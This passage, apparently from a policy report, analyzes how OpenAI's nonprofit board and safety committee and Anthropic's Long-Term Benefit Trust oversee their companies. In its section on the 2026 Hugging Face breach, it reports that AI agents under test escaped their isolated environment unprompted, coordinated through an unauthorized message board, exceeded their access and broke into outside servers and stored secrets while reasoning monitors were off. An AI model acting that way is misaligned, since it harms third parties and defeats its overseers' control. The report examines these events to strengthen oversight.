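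The duty is also hard to enforce. A case note on JD Supra calls *Marchand* a rare example of a claim that survived a motion to dismiss, though a claim against Boeing's directors later survived too. Jones Day did not think *Marchand* changed the law much. A lab with a safety committee, regular briefings and a reporting rule has already done most of what the duty requires, even if the briefings are poor. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot sue over the duty, and a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually first show that most of the board could not fairly decide whether to bring the case.

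The stockholder in *Marchand* barely cleared that last hurdle. She needed to cast doubt on eight directors, and the lower court accepted only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped raise more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. Few plaintiffs will have evidence that strong. The litigation also came years after the deaths, so the duty to monitor works mainly by making directors worry about liability in advance.

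### Decisions that never come to a vote

An approval right over releases looks stronger than a minority of seats, since its holder can stop a release however the board votes. But this depends on the wording. If the company needs the holder's approval, it can't go ahead while the holder stays silent. If the holder merely has a right to object, the release proceeds unless they use it, so a holder who hears late or is unsure what to do may miss the chance to stop it.

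Neither version helps if nobody proposes a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the Hugging Face breach to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. A committee that voted only on releases would not have voted on that model.

The decisions that mattered came much earlier and looked routine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), about a month before responders let the evaluation continue on June 27, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. But an engineer answering an alert was unlikely to think the decision belonged to a board committee.

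A wider approval right could cover more of these moments. On paper, the SSC's own right already extends beyond releases to the company's actions "relating to safety and security". A charter or contract could require approval before a lab starts a very large training run, first uses a model internally, or resumes tests after a model escapes its controls. The last requirement might have covered OpenAI's return to testing on July 7, but only if staff had recognized the earlier trouble as an escape. Whoever decides whether an event requires approval therefore has some control over when the veto applies. Requiring approval for every suspicious alert would avoid relying on that judgment, but part-time directors could not review all the alerts carefully.

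A board majority has an advantage over a veto because it can order the company to act. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved in the breach. A board majority could have required this monitoring months earlier. A body that could only approve or reject releases would have had to bargain for it, for example by refusing to approve the next commercial model until the company monitored its internal ones. That threat could be powerful at a lab that needs the revenue, provided the body knew the monitoring was missing.

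## What did OpenAI's nonprofit board manage to control?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has held most of the powers that supporters of public-interest directors ask for. It chooses the operating company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, then reversed the decision within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, the nonprofit's board directly governed the whole organization, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold its products. Investors elected none of the six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at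 Georgetown University.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the outside directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

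Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

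The board would have had little left to govern without the company's staff, and late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

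The directors who fired Altman did not explain their reasons in detail until later. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's venture fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. For example, according to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, he told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

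Sutskever had collected other complaints in a 52-page memo for the outside directors. He testified about it in October 2025, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also acknowledged that much of the memo came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

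The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

That summary and Toner's account conflict less than they seem to. The directors acted because they thought they could no longer rely on what the chief executive told them, which would weaken their oversight of every model. They were not trying to stop a particular one. But they gave employees no evidence for this concern during the five days when it might have changed some minds. They also went straight to the most drastic remedy, although they could first have ordered the safety panel to report to them directly.

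Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. His claims included breach of charitable trust, and he sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. In September 2026, after the trial, Altman was still a director and the nonprofit still held the shares that let it choose the company's board (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

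### What the two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a business that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. After pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized".

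OpenAI's October 27, 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General sets out the commitments in detail. Delaware obtained nearly the same ones.

The nonprofit keeps its power over the operating company's board as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which only the nonprofit's directors can give up. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. These rights protect the structure well because investors cannot vote the nonprofit out.

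The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the company's board must both consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The SSC is part of the nonprofit, and its approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI must give California a copy of that contract but does not have to publish it.

The SSC can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is strong because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. The agreement does not specifically mention halting a training run or a test, so to stop one, the SSC would have to rely on its approval right or its more general authority to require safeguards.

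The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) cannot sit on the company's board, but his observer rights entitle him to any safety information its directors receive. This right does not cover a failed test that staff have not reported to the directors.

Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, services and access to research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This may be the agreement's most useful clause for oversight, since the SSC could use it to obtain its own engineers.

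California's attorney general mostly receives information. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Jennings's office also planned to monitor OpenAI quarterly. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review those transactions. No clause specifically requires OpenAI to notify California of a dangerous model or a security incident.

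### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. He testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back when the committee used its authority.

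This is probably the best public evidence that mission-appointed directors have changed a safety decision at a frontier AI lab, but it is thin. Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers. Those details matter because waiting three days for a test result is a much smaller intervention than holding back a finished product for three months. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

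Not For Private Gain also checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments against the public record in September 2026. It could confirm compliance with only five and presumed it for another eight. The table covers the commitments that matter most for safety.

| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's finding | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
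| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but safety incidents raise doubts |
| SSC has an approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| SSC chair can attend company board meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter still holds the post |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | None at the time of the review |
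| Company supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of dedicated oversight staff |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Presumed compliant | No dates or contents made public |
| Annual public report on the mission | To be determined | None at the time of the review |

Some of these findings are harsher than the evidence supports. An accident at OpenAI, even a serious one, does not show that a director put stockholders' returns ahead of the mission, because staff can misjudge a risk without thinking about money. The finding on resources is more persuasive. The SSC consists of part-time directors. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and although it had hired people to run its grants, it had, as far as the public could tell, hired nobody to help oversee the company.

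At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." Critics can cite this answer, but the question was about research, so it doesn't prove that Taylor dismisses the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, a committee that reviews a company's safety work needs some technical help from people other than those it is reviewing.

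The rules that the SSC oversees were also out of date. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a "critical" level of ability, where the framework calls for the strictest precautions. By September it had designated its upcoming model Astra as critical in cybersecurity without making the update. The framework, last revised in April 2025, also did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

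OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could settle some of these questions. The company completed its restructuring in late October 2025 and promised a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. The group wanted the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the Safety and Security Committee had stepped in and what staff the committee had. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could leave out these details and write mainly about its grants and products.

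### The same people on both boards

Until September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. This overlap weakens several of the nonprofit's powers that look strongest on paper. If the company ignored the SSC, the nonprofit would have to enforce the contract against a company run by its own directors. If the nonprofit used its power to remove the company's directors, its directors would mostly be removing themselves.

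The overlap also lets the nonprofit's directors hear about the company's business firsthand, whereas directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board would depend more on reports. But directors who have just approved a sales plan for a new model may find it hard to assess the model's dangers impartially an hour later. OpenAI must train them annually on their separate duties to each board, and the company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

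In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both the nonprofit's board and the company's: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers and are profiled on its website. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily meets the requirement if "independent" only means not employed by OpenAI. Not For Private Gain objects that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI industry.

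In September, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC but only observes the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When the Foundation announced his appointment, Christiano called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and the SSC's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever."

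Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board. It may not meet California's version, which calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", apart from the Safety and Security Committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board. A lawsuit over this would be odd, and Christiano probably serves the clause's purpose better than an existing director would.

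Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals prevent a conflict of interest, since he could otherwise be testing a model for the government while deciding on its release for OpenAI. But the government loses his help with evaluations, for which he is unusually well qualified, and OpenAI's committee gains less from his government post than one might expect from his job title.

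### The Hugging Face breach

Kolter's two delays show that the SSC can affect releases. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of its oversight, because the danger arose while staff were still training and testing models.

The attack came from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Many of the agents got stuck on very difficult tasks. Without any person telling them to, they escaped their isolated environment and searched other organizations' systems for the answers.

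Around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI has said the events did not affect its customers' data.

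The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August account.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call responders, who let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Agents crash an internal server | The security team, which opens an incident and later rebuilds the server |
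| July 7–8 | Evaluations resume, and agents regain internet access | Staff know of the restart but apparently not of the new escape |
| July 11 | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers | Apparently nobody |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach | Apparently nobody connects it with OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | The security team |
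| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public also learns that the SSC is overseeing the review |

OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of the attack. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team discovered the activity. California alleges that OpenAI has said it became aware only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, an internal alert prompted its investigation three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

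The SSC appears in the public record only after the attack. It oversaw OpenAI's review and received regular briefings on new security controls and their effects, and OpenAI planned to go over the results with it at the end. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the SSC about the message board in May, the alert in June or the server crash in July.

The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, so the SSC, a committee of part-time directors, probably did not know about it either. It seems unfair to blame the SSC for failing to stop the July 7 restart unless evidence emerges that it knew of the earlier trouble.

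A better criticism concerns the rules that were in place beforehand. OpenAI used its reasoning monitors on much of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The SSC's mandate covers safety and security practices in model development, and even a part-time committee can ask months in advance which dangerous tests will run without monitoring. If the SSC asked and accepted the gap, it judged badly, but if nobody told it about the gap, the main failure was in reporting.

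OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These changes are sensible, and they suit fast-moving problems much better than a board vote would. But in describing them, OpenAI did not give its Safety and Security Committee a part in approving restarts or specify which alerts would reach the committee.

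Management also slowed its own work. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. According to Not For Private Gain, the company then announced that it had restarted its largest run on August 28. The SSC's approval right ought to cover a safety decision like the restart, but the group's account doesn't mention any role for the committee.

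### The states investigate

Other officials acted before the SSC finished. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24 over what he called a "complete lack of oversight". In September Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

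California and Delaware, the two states that had negotiated the restructuring, then opened investigations. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Delaware's investigation could reveal more about the nonprofit's directors, because its attorney general can ask on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries whether the board did its job.

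California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, names both the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These allegations have not yet been proved in court.

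Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may not count the same things, and some of the 80 may have been minor. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings that California had negotiated a year earlier did not give the state the information it needed.

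*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, a separate independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. It also complained that California was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. This response has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing, and OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of its own failure. But those disclosures came after the attack and reveal little about what the nonprofit's directors knew or did before it.

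California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, rather than under the restructuring agreement. The state can therefore challenge the conduct itself without having to prove that the SSC neglected its duties. The size of the fines would depend on how the court counts violations, since the law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices he objects to, and such an order could constrain OpenAI's testing more tightly than the SSC is known to have done.

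Some critics also want California to revisit the agreement. As OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public, the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight and protects against conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. This matters because the committee's approval right over the company comes from the contract.

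The Foundation's committee, the SSC, is supposed to criticize the company's safety practices candidly, but the Foundation is now defending itself alongside the company in California's lawsuit over those practices. Harsh criticism of the company's testing could help the state's case, so the committee's lawyers may well advise it to write less.

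## Does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust put the public interest in charge?

Anthropic separates the people who guard its mission from its board, while at OpenAI the two groups are mostly the same people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who own no stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors. This separation adds a step between the trustees and any decision about a model. Anthropic's founders gained considerable formal power when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

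### How the trustees could affect a safety decision

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) defines as one that trustees manage to achieve a purpose, with no particular people as beneficiaries. According to Anthropic, the trustees must ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The trustees may therefore give stockholders' returns some weight, unlike OpenAI's directors, who must ignore those returns when they make a safety decision.

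The trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share. The share carries no right to profits, but it generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing companies make before selling shares to the public. The board oversees the chief executive, whose staff train, test and release the models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

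If the trustees thought a planned release was dangerous, they could advise the chief executive against it or urge the directors they had chosen to call a vote. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them and hope that the new ones voted differently. This would take time, and the new directors would still have to use their own judgment. Air Products' nominees to the Airgas board, for example, turned against its takeover bid.

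Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which analyzes the charter as it stood in early October, gives as examples handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors but no power to veto the action, and neither example covers an ordinary release to customers.

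The trust is most directly involved in safety decisions through its role in releases under Anthropic's scaling policy. But the board can change that policy after consulting the trust, so that role is less secure than the trustees' right to elect directors.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it wanted the trustees to think about extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They might, for example, make sure that executives had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Choosing directors is a sensible way to do that, since directors can decide what executives are paid for, but it would not easily stop a single experiment.

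### Who the trustees and directors are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making a new appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block an appointment, but it gives management time to argue against a candidate.

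The table lists the people in office in October 2026.

| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee and chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist; chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 |
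| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science |
| Vacant | Trustee | |
| Reed Hastings | Director, chosen by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director, chosen by the trust | Former official in Trump's White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, chosen by the trust | Runs the drug company Novartis |
| Vacant | Director, for the trust to choose | |
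| Dario Amodei | Director, chosen by common stockholders | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder; AI researcher |
| Daniela Amodei | Director, chosen by common stockholders | Anthropic's president and co-founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director, chosen by investors | Venture capital investor |

The S-1 describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, though Stubbs may come closest. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology, and has written about whether researchers can reproduce results they obtained with AI. Fontaine knows national security, which covers some of the dangers of AI.

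The original trustees included Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). No current trustee has Christiano's technical background. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

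The trustees' main job is to choose directors, so their own lack of AI safety expertise would matter less if they had appointed people who had it. So far they have chosen four business executives, one of whom has left. Of the six directors in office in October, only Dario Amodei had worked on AI safety research, and he is the person the others are supposed to supervise. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, and has often had to judge whether the evidence about a potentially harmful product was good enough. But he would need help to tell whether a test of a model had missed something.

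The prospect of a job at Anthropic could also compromise trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. No public evidence suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a financial interest in pleasing its management, even without owning shares. The trust would benefit from a waiting period like the one in the Sanders bill.

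### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic planned to give the trust control of the board gradually. Under the 2023 design, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it chose a gradual handover because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental structure and thought young companies worked best with few people to satisfy. It promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

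The first director the trust chose was Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, who joined the board in 2024. Hastings followed in 2025 and Liddell in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had chosen him, so loops worked it out by elimination. By then the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, directors chosen by the trust became a majority for the first time.

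The trust could probably have appointed a majority sooner. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, dates the final step of the handover to November 2024. If that is right, the trustees had the right to a majority for about 17 months before they used it. A careful search takes time, but Anthropic released several generations of models in those months.

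The trust's majority in office also didn't last. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by October 7, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted against the delay, he could have decided the matter in management's favor.

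Even with every seat filled, the trust may not be free to choose all four of its directors. According to Zinner, one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. A majority on the seven-member board takes four votes, so anyone who could refuse a candidate for that seat could keep the trust one director short of a majority.

### What the founders gained when Anthropic went public

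Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company now has five classes of stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
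| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

The founders' Class F share lets them decide almost every general stockholder vote and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

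*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes some limits on the arrangement. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes, so public investors gain influence when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Class T share has no such end date, so the trust should become the strongest single power at Anthropic as founders leave.

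Anthropic has also planned for the period after the founders' share is gone. The board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect. If the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public benefit, but this protection is weak because the law gives PBC directors so much freedom.

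For now, the new structure strongly protects Anthropic's leaders from outside investors. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but both hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote. (This stock is unrelated to the Class N shares through which OpenAI's nonprofit controls its company.) Amazon and Google can still put pressure on Anthropic in other ways, since both supply it with computing power and Google has promised it financing.

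The founders are harder to check. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, which reduces what they stand to gain from a risky release. The pledge doesn't address other reasons for going ahead, such as wanting to beat a rival or believing that Anthropic will handle a dangerous technology better than anyone else.

### Who can overrule or end the trust?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's commitment to safety. The answer depends on the decision being made.

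| Decision | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Choose four of the seven directors | The trust, with an extra approval for one seat |
| Choose the other three | The founders |
| Settle a general stockholder vote | The founders |
| Replace the chief executive or delay a model | A majority of the board |
| Overrule the trust | The founders together with employees |

The last row is based on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, which is that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI says cover specified protections. Press coverage of the filing does not make clear what share of the employees' votes the founders would need.

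Earlier accounts of the trust gave a different figure, 85 percent, and presented it as a power of stockholders in general. That figure comes from the older charter, which allowed two ways to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As Longterm Wiki quotes it, one depended at least partly on the holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85 percent of the company's total voting power. These thresholds applied from one year after the final step of the handover, or about November 2025. They followed Anthropic's 2023 promise that the necessary majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

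Anthropic then rewrote its charter in September 2026 to prepare for the stock sale. loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was not public at the time. The 85 percent rule describes the company at an earlier stage than the S-1 does, so readers can't rely on it to tell who can now end the trust.

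The old test would also work very differently with the new shares. Suppose a change needed 85 percent of general votes. Outside investors could never reach that without the founders, since all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent. The founders, with 50.1 percent, could reach it by winning over the holders of about 70 percent of Class A votes, which would add the other 34.9 points. Under any rule based on general votes, investors would need the founders' agreement to remove the trust.

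### Is a failsafe sensible, or does it make the trust powerless?

In 2023, Anthropic gave a fair reason for the failsafe. The structure was untested, and new institutions rarely work perfectly at first. If nobody but the trustees could change the rules, an incompetent or corrupt trust could control a very powerful company forever, because trustees choose their own successors and no voter or regulator can remove them. Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement and meant the failsafe for cases where agreement was impossible.

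The best-known criticism, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Such a trust might avoid confronting stockholders because it expected to lose, and outsiders would then never see the stockholders use their power over it.

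This criticism is weaker in one respect now that the trust can fill most of the board's seats. Its directors could delay a model or replace the chief executive even if every outside investor objected, and those investors couldn't undo the decision on their own. If the main danger is that outside investors will push Anthropic to cut corners, the trust and the founders together are a strong defense.

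The criticism is stronger if the danger comes from the founders. Two of them run the company and sit on its board, so they are among the people the trust's directors must be able to refuse. If four directors chosen by the trust voted to hold back a profitable model for six months and the founders disagreed, the founders could not replace those directors on their own. They could ask the staff to help them overrule the trust, but the delay would stand if the staff refused.

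Employees would then decide. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they care about safety, and some would know more about the model than any director does, so they would be better judges than outside stockholders. But many also own Anthropic shares, report to the founders and have spent months building the model. They would apparently have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to quit when they sided with their chief executive in 2023.

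A better failsafe would leave out the people the trust is meant to check. Anthropic could let a court remove trustees who neglected their purpose, or require an outside body's consent before the founders and employees could overrule the trust. Either would deal with a bad trust without letting management bypass a good one. Anthropic could also publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, a separate contract that loops thinks might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

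### Signs of influence

The trust's influence is clearest in the makeup of the board, because investors and founders would otherwise have chosen all seven directors. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, were directors chosen by the trust. If that committee receives good information and has real authority, it could influence particular safety decisions more than the trustees do.

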